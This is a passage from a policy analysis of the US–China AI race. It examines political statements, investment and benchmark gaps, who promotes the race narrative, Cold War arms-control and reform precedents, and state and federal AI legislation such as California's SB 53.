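President Trump uses the race as a reason to reject restraint. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation might be needed but named none. He also argued that winning the race would help to deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping,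 he ruled out both "brakes" and cooperation with China, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

These statements show a motive, which a budget cannot. They also reverse one argument for racing. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Trump says the country is "leading China by a lot" and treats this as a reason not to do so.

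In mid-November 2026, the menu of the White House website listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the president's top priorities (White House, *ICYMI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", but *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that American documents would use this term for AI in general. The slogan is therefore no evidence of a programme to build AI that far exceeds human ability.

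### Chinese statements

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, announced a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. China's most detailed current strategy is AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025. It aims to put AI to use in industry, science, public services and daily life, with a target of more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent purpose is to strengthen the economy as the population ages.

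China's five-year plan for 2026–30, released in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't specify how much effort China will make. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which mattered because they came into wide use.

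Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in three stages: AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has commercial reasons to announce such a goal, as American companies do, but it had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading developers, have also said they want to build AGI.

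There are other signs that the Chinese state takes advanced AI seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. A government would take that kind of precaution if it thought its scientists held valuable secrets.

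The evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence is stronger, partly because it includes what the government has done as well as what it has written. China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power. Because it is short of advanced chips, it would need to do so for a state-led attempt to build AGI by training ever larger models, the method American companies favour. For many of their best models, Chinese companies also publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop them. AI capability is also widely dispersed in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery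 firm and a maker of household goods.

However, this behaviour might reflect China's constraints more than its preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to commit everything to computing power and AGI, since they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, better Chinese chips could change the strategy. Gul reports that Meituan, the food-delivery firm, trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. The documents and actions to date support a fairly confident judgement that Beijing's priority is wide use of AI and that it treats AGI as something to explore. They support a much weaker judgement about what Beijing would do if it had as many chips as the United States.

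### Money, chips and the gap between models

Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending because private investment excludes state funds and what large companies spend on their own data centres. Alibaba's commitment alone comes to nearly $18 billion a year, more than the whole Chinese figure. But American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their data centres, so the ratio of total spending could still be large.

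Computing power is a better guide to who can train the largest models, and the gap there is also wide. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more.

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones vary widely:

- 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index, published in April 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023
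- 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, in Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)
- around 3% in October 2026, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper
- seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI
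- up to nine months in the near future, in a warning from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models can look small as a percentage but large in months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which DeepSeek's V3.2, released at the start of December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scored 154.0, so the Chinese model was 6% behind. But V3.2 was roughly level, given the margins of error, with OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and had come out seven and a half months earlier, in April. Percentages also depend on the scale. The zero point of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, and on a test that every top model nearly passes, all gaps look small.

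Whether China appears to have caught up with the US also depends on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, so a reader could use the same release to argue either side.

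The delay in months is the more useful measure for policy. If the United States leads by seven months, the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up almost all of its lead unless China also slowed down. This figure covers only released models, and the gap between the most advanced systems inside companies could be smaller or larger.

### Who promotes the race story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could do harm whether or not anyone was racing. They assessed the dangers of the narrative separately from those of an actual race, and feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict would rise.

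In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the chips are down*, a study of technology companies as power brokers. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, sets out much of their evidence. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, both argued for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and won large defence contracts in the same period. OpenAI's submission to the consultation on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents that Anthropic and Google also pointed to foreign competition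 in their submissions.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses set out the link between fast AI development and American values, and that several senators then took it up. This order is some evidence that the witnesses influenced the senators. It does not show that they changed anyone's mind, since senators choose whom to invite and many had worried about China for years.

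In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race between the United States and China for global dominance largely "a fiction" and argues that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. If he is right, the US government could reduce much of the pressure to race without China's help, by restraining companies under its own jurisdiction.

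A financial interest in a claim does not make it false. Some people who warn about China stand to gain from doing so, but others, such as researchers who fear an authoritarian superintelligence, appear sincere. Companies that use the same story also disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling to the world. The sceptics also have financial ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research centres that shaped the Biden administration's policy towards China.

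At a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, called the race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for cooperation on safety. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, objected that two of the four panellists were affiliated with the Chinese government. A government that was secretly racing would want its rival to hear the same message, which is a reason to give little weight to statements from either government and more to where AI chips go.

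Some direct evidence suggests that the story of an AI race makes preparation harder. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organisation New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes the security dilemma affecting a domestic debate.

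### Priorities outside the two leading countries

Most governments have no prospect of building the most advanced AI, and their joint documents are mainly about other problems. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Turbov found that these bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, help for workers to adapt, data protection, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. He had expected rivalry between the United States and China to split them into camps.

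The methods differ, for example on transparency. ASEAN's approach is to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials to make the final decision. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and challenge decisions. He argues that countries could therefore cooperate without first agreeing on identical laws.

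The study shows that domestic preparation is on the agenda well beyond the United States and China, but it is weaker evidence that governments are carrying it out. International bodies usually publish only what all their members can accept, which favours broad aims over disputed ones, and a category as wide as "workforce adaptation" will make many documents look alike. The United States and China belong to several of these bodies, so a government can sign such a text while still racing.

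### Does it matter who is first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to doubt that being first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that gains most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, is the one that spreads them through its whole economy. These technologies find uses in almost every industry, and Ding argues that their largest effects on productivity come decades after the invention. His account differs from the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting the profits while others catch up.

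Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many kinds of manufacturing and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese firms were strong in electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, universities and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt a new technology to local needs.

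If Ding is right, some domestic preparation is a way of competing, because a government that trains technicians and builds agencies able to use AI also strengthens its position against its rival. But his argument gives no direct reason to fund unemployment insurance, and it supports safety rules only where they make businesses and the public more willing to use AI. It also makes AI Plus look like a serious bid for national power, although setting an adoption target doesn't guarantee that China will meet it. In earlier work, Ding found that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

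Ding's theory rests on a small number of cases, and countries differ in many other ways that affect growth, such as size and natural resources. People who, like Aschenbrenner, expect the first superintelligence to be decisive object more fundamentally that it could do the engineering itself, whereas electricity could spread only as people trained as electricians and redesigned factories. A country with the best system might then need no large pool of human engineers, and could complete in a few years what took decades in Ding's cases. It could also use its military advantage to stop a rival from catching up.

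How well this reply works depends on what would limit the spread of superintelligence. AI could make up for a shortage of skilled people, but the need for power stations, factories and new laws would slow the winner too. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

The disagreement affects how easily rivals could hold back, because in the game-theory models restraint is easier when losing does less harm. Governments that accept Ding's account would expect to lose little by coming second, as long as they could obtain the technology and their economies were ready to use it. Governments that expect the first superintelligence to be decisive would not expect that readiness to protect them, and would need some other assurance before they slowed down.

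## Historical cases: how earlier rivalries affected arms control and reform at home

For the four decades of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each saw their rivalry as a threat to its survival. Yet the American government passed major reforms at home in those years, and the two governments reached agreements about some of their most dangerous weapons. This makes the Cold War a good case for studying whether fear of a rival helps a country prepare, and what lets rivals show restraint when they don't trust each other.

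### Sputnik and the schools

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and many Americans took this as proof that Soviet schools were better than their own. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 became law eleven months later. It authorised $295 million over four years for low-interest student loans and $280 million for equipment to teach science, mathematics and foreign languages, along with up to 5,500 fellowships. Congress still had to vote the money each year, up to these limits. In the first year the loans and equipment came to $117.5 million, about 0.3% of a defence budget of roughly $38 billion.

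Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass a bill for a decade. Stewart McClure, then chief clerk of the Senate committee in charge of education, recalled in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983) that the Senate passed many bills but all of them died in the House. Business groups opposed federal spending on schools, Catholics wanted a share for their own schools, and southern members would not vote for money that came with a ban on racial discrimination. McClure sent his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, a memo describing Sputnik as an opportunity. He also claimed credit for the law's "God-awful" title, which nobody could attack. The House sponsor, Carl Elliott, reacted to the launch by saying, "This is our chance to do something," one of his staff told WHYY in *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

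Critics of the law agree with its sponsors on this point. FEE, a libertarian organisation, notes that members of Congress recognised the defence rationale as a "sales argument". The rivalry explains why a bill passed in 1958, but some people had wanted one long before then, and without them the shock might have produced nothing for education.

The defence label also affected which kinds of education received money. A competing bill, which the leaders of the main teachers' organisation preferred, would have paid for school buildings and higher salaries at a time when some classes had more than 40 children. It never reached the floor of either house. In *The NDEA and American Education*, a review of Wayne Urban's history of the law, Davis (2011) agrees with Urban that the law helped universities far more than schools and had very little effect on school science. However, the label could also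 cover spending with a weaker link to defence. Davis complains that the language money strengthened Spanish and French when Russian and Chinese would have been more useful for defence, and another part of the law paid to train school counsellors.

Similar bills to fund buildings and salaries had failed for years before Sputnik, so it would be too strong to say that the rivalry displaced this one. Congress finally passed broad aid to schools in 1965, as part of President Johnson's campaign against poverty. By then the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had barred federal money for segregated programmes, so that issue was no longer in dispute in education bills.

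### The missile gap

Sputnik also added to fears that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles faster than the United States. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs, first obtained in August 1960, gradually showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961, an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States, though the true number was probably about four.

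The build-up continued even after satellites showed what weapons Moscow had, because the Pentagon was building against what Moscow might have several years later. Kennedy's administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, now plainly behind, began a large build-up of its own. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

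The mistaken belief was not the only cause, since Eisenhower had started the Minuteman programme and the air force wanted more missiles than it got. But the episode suggests that reliably measuring today's gap between American and Chinese AI models would calm the race only a little if each side still feared what the other might release next year.

### Civil rights

A rival can also affect reform because foreigners can choose which country to admire. The historian Mary Dudziak made this argument about American race relations in an article, *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), and later in a book. According to the publisher's summary of the book, racism in the United States was a principal theme of Soviet propaganda and an obstacle to American aims in Africa, Asia and Latin America, so each lynching harmed foreign relations. Activists gained influence because the government wanted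 a better image.

American officials argued that racial discrimination at home hurt the country abroad. The Justice Department's 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on school segregation, quoted the secretary of state on this damage. In September 1957, ten days before the launch of Sputnik, Eisenhower sent troops to enforce the integration of a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told television viewers that America's enemies were gloating over the scene.

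The same concern for appearances held reform back. According to Cameron Blevins' notes on *Cold War Civil Rights*, Dudziak argues that the need to look good abroad helped silence people who wanted deeper changes. The singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism on tours overseas, lost his passport in 1950 and did not get it back until 1958. A government that cares mainly about its reputation can stop reforming once the most visible injustice has gone, or simply publicise its successes better.

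It is hard to say how much the Cold War contributed to desegregation. Black organisations had been fighting segregation in court since the 1930s, and the Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown* does not mention foreign affairs. As with the education law, the rivalry gave an existing movement a new argument that powerful people were willing to hear. The argument worked best for changes that people abroad could see, but they would not notice many of the measures that would prepare a society for AI, such as a better-run unemployment office.

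### Do military build-ups crowd out social spending?

*How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) tests the trade-off between "guns and butter" on 113 military build-ups in 22 countries since 1870, excluding the two world wars. The average build-up lasted five years and added about 1.5% of GDP to military spending. The paper compares the growth of other budgets during build-ups with their growth in ordinary years, and finds that governments rarely cut welfare, health or education but mostly borrowed and raised taxes. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026), which covers 114 build-ups in 20 countries, finds that taxes stayed higher for 15 years or more.

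Their sample is mostly major powers and European countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers 215 build-ups in 164 countries since 1946, and 88% of them took place in emerging and developing economies. It also found no clear crowding out on average, and none in peacetime. But social spending fell in real terms when a country was fighting on its own territory, had just done so, or soon would.

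In about a quarter of the IMF's cases, governments paid for the build-up mainly by taking money from other budgets. Within three years, these budgets shrank by more than 20% in real terms, or about 2% of GDP, and roughly half of the cut fell on health, education and social protection. This social share is the informative result, because the IMF's economists grouped the cases by how governments had paid, so some cuts to other budgets were true by definition.

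How much a country already owes seems to matter. Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *How governments finance and defund military spending*, estimated how governments in 167 countries pay for each extra 1% of GDP that they spend on the military:

| Source of the money | All countries | Low-debt countries | High-debt countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 62% | 75% | 41% |
| Higher taxes | 20% | 11% | 33% |
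| Cuts in civilian spending | 18% | 14% | 26% |

They also found that larger build-ups came with deeper cuts to civilian spending. Build-ups usually add to debt, which leaves a country less room to protect its social budget during the next one.

Some studies of poorer countries find a stronger trade-off. *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects* (David, Miningou and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to data from 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2023. Two of them, one looking at what followed surges in military spending and the other at spending that a government's usual behaviour would not have predicted, gave no clear result. The preferred method tried to isolate changes in military spending that were unrelated to the health and education budgets. It found that a typical large increase (one standard deviation) in the military's share of the budget lowered the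 shares of health and education by about one percentage point. Health lost money sooner than education, and mainly in countries with little access to foreign aid. An earlier study of nearly 200 countries, summarised in the Peace Science Digest's *When Countries Increase Their Military Budgets, They Decrease Public Health Spending*, found that 1% more military spending was associated with 0.62% less health spending, and 0.96% less in poorer countries. David and colleagues point out that this study did not follow the effects over time, and they cite another, of 29 mostly rich countries, in which military and social spending rose together.

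These results suggest that a rich country at peace usually funds both military and civilian programs, while one that is poor, indebted or at war may not. They are less informative about an AI race, which puts little direct pressure on the federal budget because most of the money is private. General rearmament may compete more directly for the money needed to prepare societies for AI. Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026), in *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices*, note that the average past build-up was about as large as the one NATO members need to reach their new spending target by 2035.

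Budget data also miss the other forms of crowding out, because they do not record what officials had no time to consider or which rules a legislature dropped. The absence of cuts is also weak reassurance when most of the preparation for AI does not exist yet. Marzian and Trebesch describe how Britain made room for rearmament in the mid-1930s by halting the growth of its education and social spending, without cutting either. A similar freeze would stop almost any new programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

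### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how this radical proposal became official policy. People had just lived through a catastrophic war and seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The scientists who had built the bombs campaigned for international control, and pragmatic officials joined them for different reasons. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, accepted the idea after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in talks with Moscow.

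The first detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. The authority would spread those facilities among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the plan collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet counter-proposal called for the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

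Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could still withdraw. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building bombs. By mid-1946 neither government expected agreement, and both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had so many reasons to fail that removing one would probably not have saved them. Both countries continued their bomb programmes during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the number of warheads worldwide rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

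The failure is a warning for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States first secures its lead in AI and then offers its rival terms. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union hurried to end it. Aschenbrenner could answer that a few bombs were not decisive but superintelligence would be. But a rival that believed this would have even more reason to hurry before the offer came.

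Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, traces part of today's nuclear safeguards system to Baruch's plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites but owns no mines or bombs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) argues that, for AI, partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That is reasonable, but the weaker agency came too late to prevent the arms race that Baruch's plan was meant to stop.

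### Agreements about conduct

The superpowers found it easier to agree on how to behave with their weapons than on giving them up. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Nikita Khrushchev had his final offer read out on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". The crisis had frightened both leaders, the link was cheap, and neither side had to disclose or surrender anything. The hotline did not limit weapons or stop the arms race, but it was useful in crises such as the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

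The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed dangerous encounters between Soviet and American warships. The ships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes manoeuvred to intimidate. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Naval officers from both countries also met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity.

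Both navies benefited from fewer collisions, regardless of which was ahead, and a captain could see immediately if the other side broke the rules. In terms of the game-theory models, this is close to a pure trust game in which violations are detected without delay. American naval officials reported fewer serious incidents afterwards, although relations between the two countries were also improving for other reasons. The US–China channel for AI incidents discussed in 2026 is a similar arrangement. Such arrangements can prevent a war that neither side wants, but they place no limits on the race itself.

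### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons, including their development and production. Agreement was possible because the United States had already decided to stop and had little to lose by doing so. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 after advisers told him that germ weapons were unreliable, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

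The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some American scientists found plausible for years. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, about 17 years after the convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

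Some former participants said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had closed its programme, but without inspections it had no convincing way to prove this. Verification would therefore have helped the United States, as well as exposing the side that was cheating.

The Biological Weapons Convention still set a standard that governments do not want to be caught breaking, and few have openly defended biological weapons since. Its weakness did little to upset the balance of power, because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet laboratories produced. If a secret lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner expects, a violation could be disastrous even if it stayed hidden for far less than 17 years.

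### How well the analogy with AI holds

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them, and analysts often choose them to support a policy. Other rivalries produced no law like the one that followed Sputnik and no hotline, and few people write about them. Zaidi and Dafoe treat atomic control from 1943 to 1951 as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn from how people reasoned and reacted at each stage rather than from how the story ended. A handful of cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that bitter rivals never agree or that a race always deprives reform of resources, but it can't show how likely rivals are to agree on AI or how likely an AI race is to hold back reform.

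AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make some lessons hard to transfer. States owned and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Before an American president can use a hotline to explain an AI accident, the company has to report it to the government. But a government can restrain a private developer through ordinary law, without disarming itself.

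Civilian use is a larger obstacle. The planners of 1946 could propose an authority to take over the whole nuclear industry because the industry hardly existed. AI already runs through the economy, so a similar authority would control a large part of ordinary business. Biology is a closer comparison, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft partly to protect its companies' trade secrets.

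Trained AI models are harder to inspect than missile silos, which are visible in satellite photographs. Anyone with the file can copy a model, and its abilities can change after an inspector has left. Most proposals for inspecting AI start with chips and data centres because they are easier to find. Inspectors would also have less margin for error than they had with warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful.

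The risk of losing control of a superintelligence seems to be the difference most favourable to restraint, because it would threaten the winner too. With nuclear weapons, the main danger to each side came from the other's missiles. But the risk of losing control encourages restraint only if leaders believe in it, and they may not. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people could easily imagine what an atomic bomb would do because they had seen it, while AI accidents sound more theoretical. Even a visible accident may not be enough. The Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens, but their government hid the cause and kept the programme going for more than a decade.

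## The legislative record: how the race argument has shaped rules at home

During the Cold War, supporters of school aid and civil rights cited rivalry with the Soviet Union to argue for their bills. In AI policy, politicians have more often cited rivalry with China to argue against rules. That argument has failed more often than one would expect given its prominence.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

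The United States has no general federal AI law, so most American AI rules come from the states. Congress can override these rules, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules made it harder for American companies to compete with China (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). OpenAI's Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

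Cruz had to rework the ban to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Under his version, only states that held back from regulating AI would receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Most Republican governors opposed it, as did parents whose children had died after harm online. Cruz then offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year ban with exemptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. She backed out of the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

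That margin overstates the opposition. The ban had seemed likely enough to survive only hours earlier that its fate was uncertain, and even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise collapsed. But the argument about China did not outweigh concerns about child safety and states' rights in a Republican-majority Senate. Cruz said afterwards that China was among those who had "hated the moratorium".

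### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of a ban tried again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump also objected that state laws forced companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders.

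A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump used indirect means. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose part of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, and he told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. He also told his advisers to draft a law that would override state rules except in a few areas, including child safety, which had been one of the main grounds for objection in the Senate.

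The first big court fight was in Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the state's law against discrimination by AI systems was the only one Trump's order singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity policies).

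Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. State legislators also wrote a compromise bill that removed compulsory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Federal pressure probably contributed to this retreat, but the legislature had already postponed the law once before xAI sued. The Justice Department also attacked the law as discriminatory, an argument that does not depend on competition with China over AI.

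Other states still passed AI laws. New York's governor signed a safety law for frontier developers about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed one in 2026. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). In June, Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026) reported that the White House had offered to support new online safety laws, including age checks, if Congress overrode state AI laws. The size of the offer suggests that the race argument had not been enough to win the votes. Congress had still not overridden the state laws in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal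 attempt to do so since the order.

### California's SB 53

California is home to most of the leading American developers, so its laws reach them even when Congress doesn't act. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue developers over severe harm. His veto message mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

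A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The law gives California no power to stop a model's release.

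In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them choose their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose their evidence and lets public bodies check it. The results are supposed to help legislators write better laws later. They argue that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

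SB 53 is a counter-example to the claim that a race leaves no room for safety rules. There is no sign that it slowed anyone down, and the same report notes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after it passed. But such a light law was unlikely to cause much delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research organisation's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The race argument may therefore have affected how strict the laws were, even where it did not stop them, though ordinary lobbying would produce the same pattern.

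### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that a safety group criticised as too weak. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

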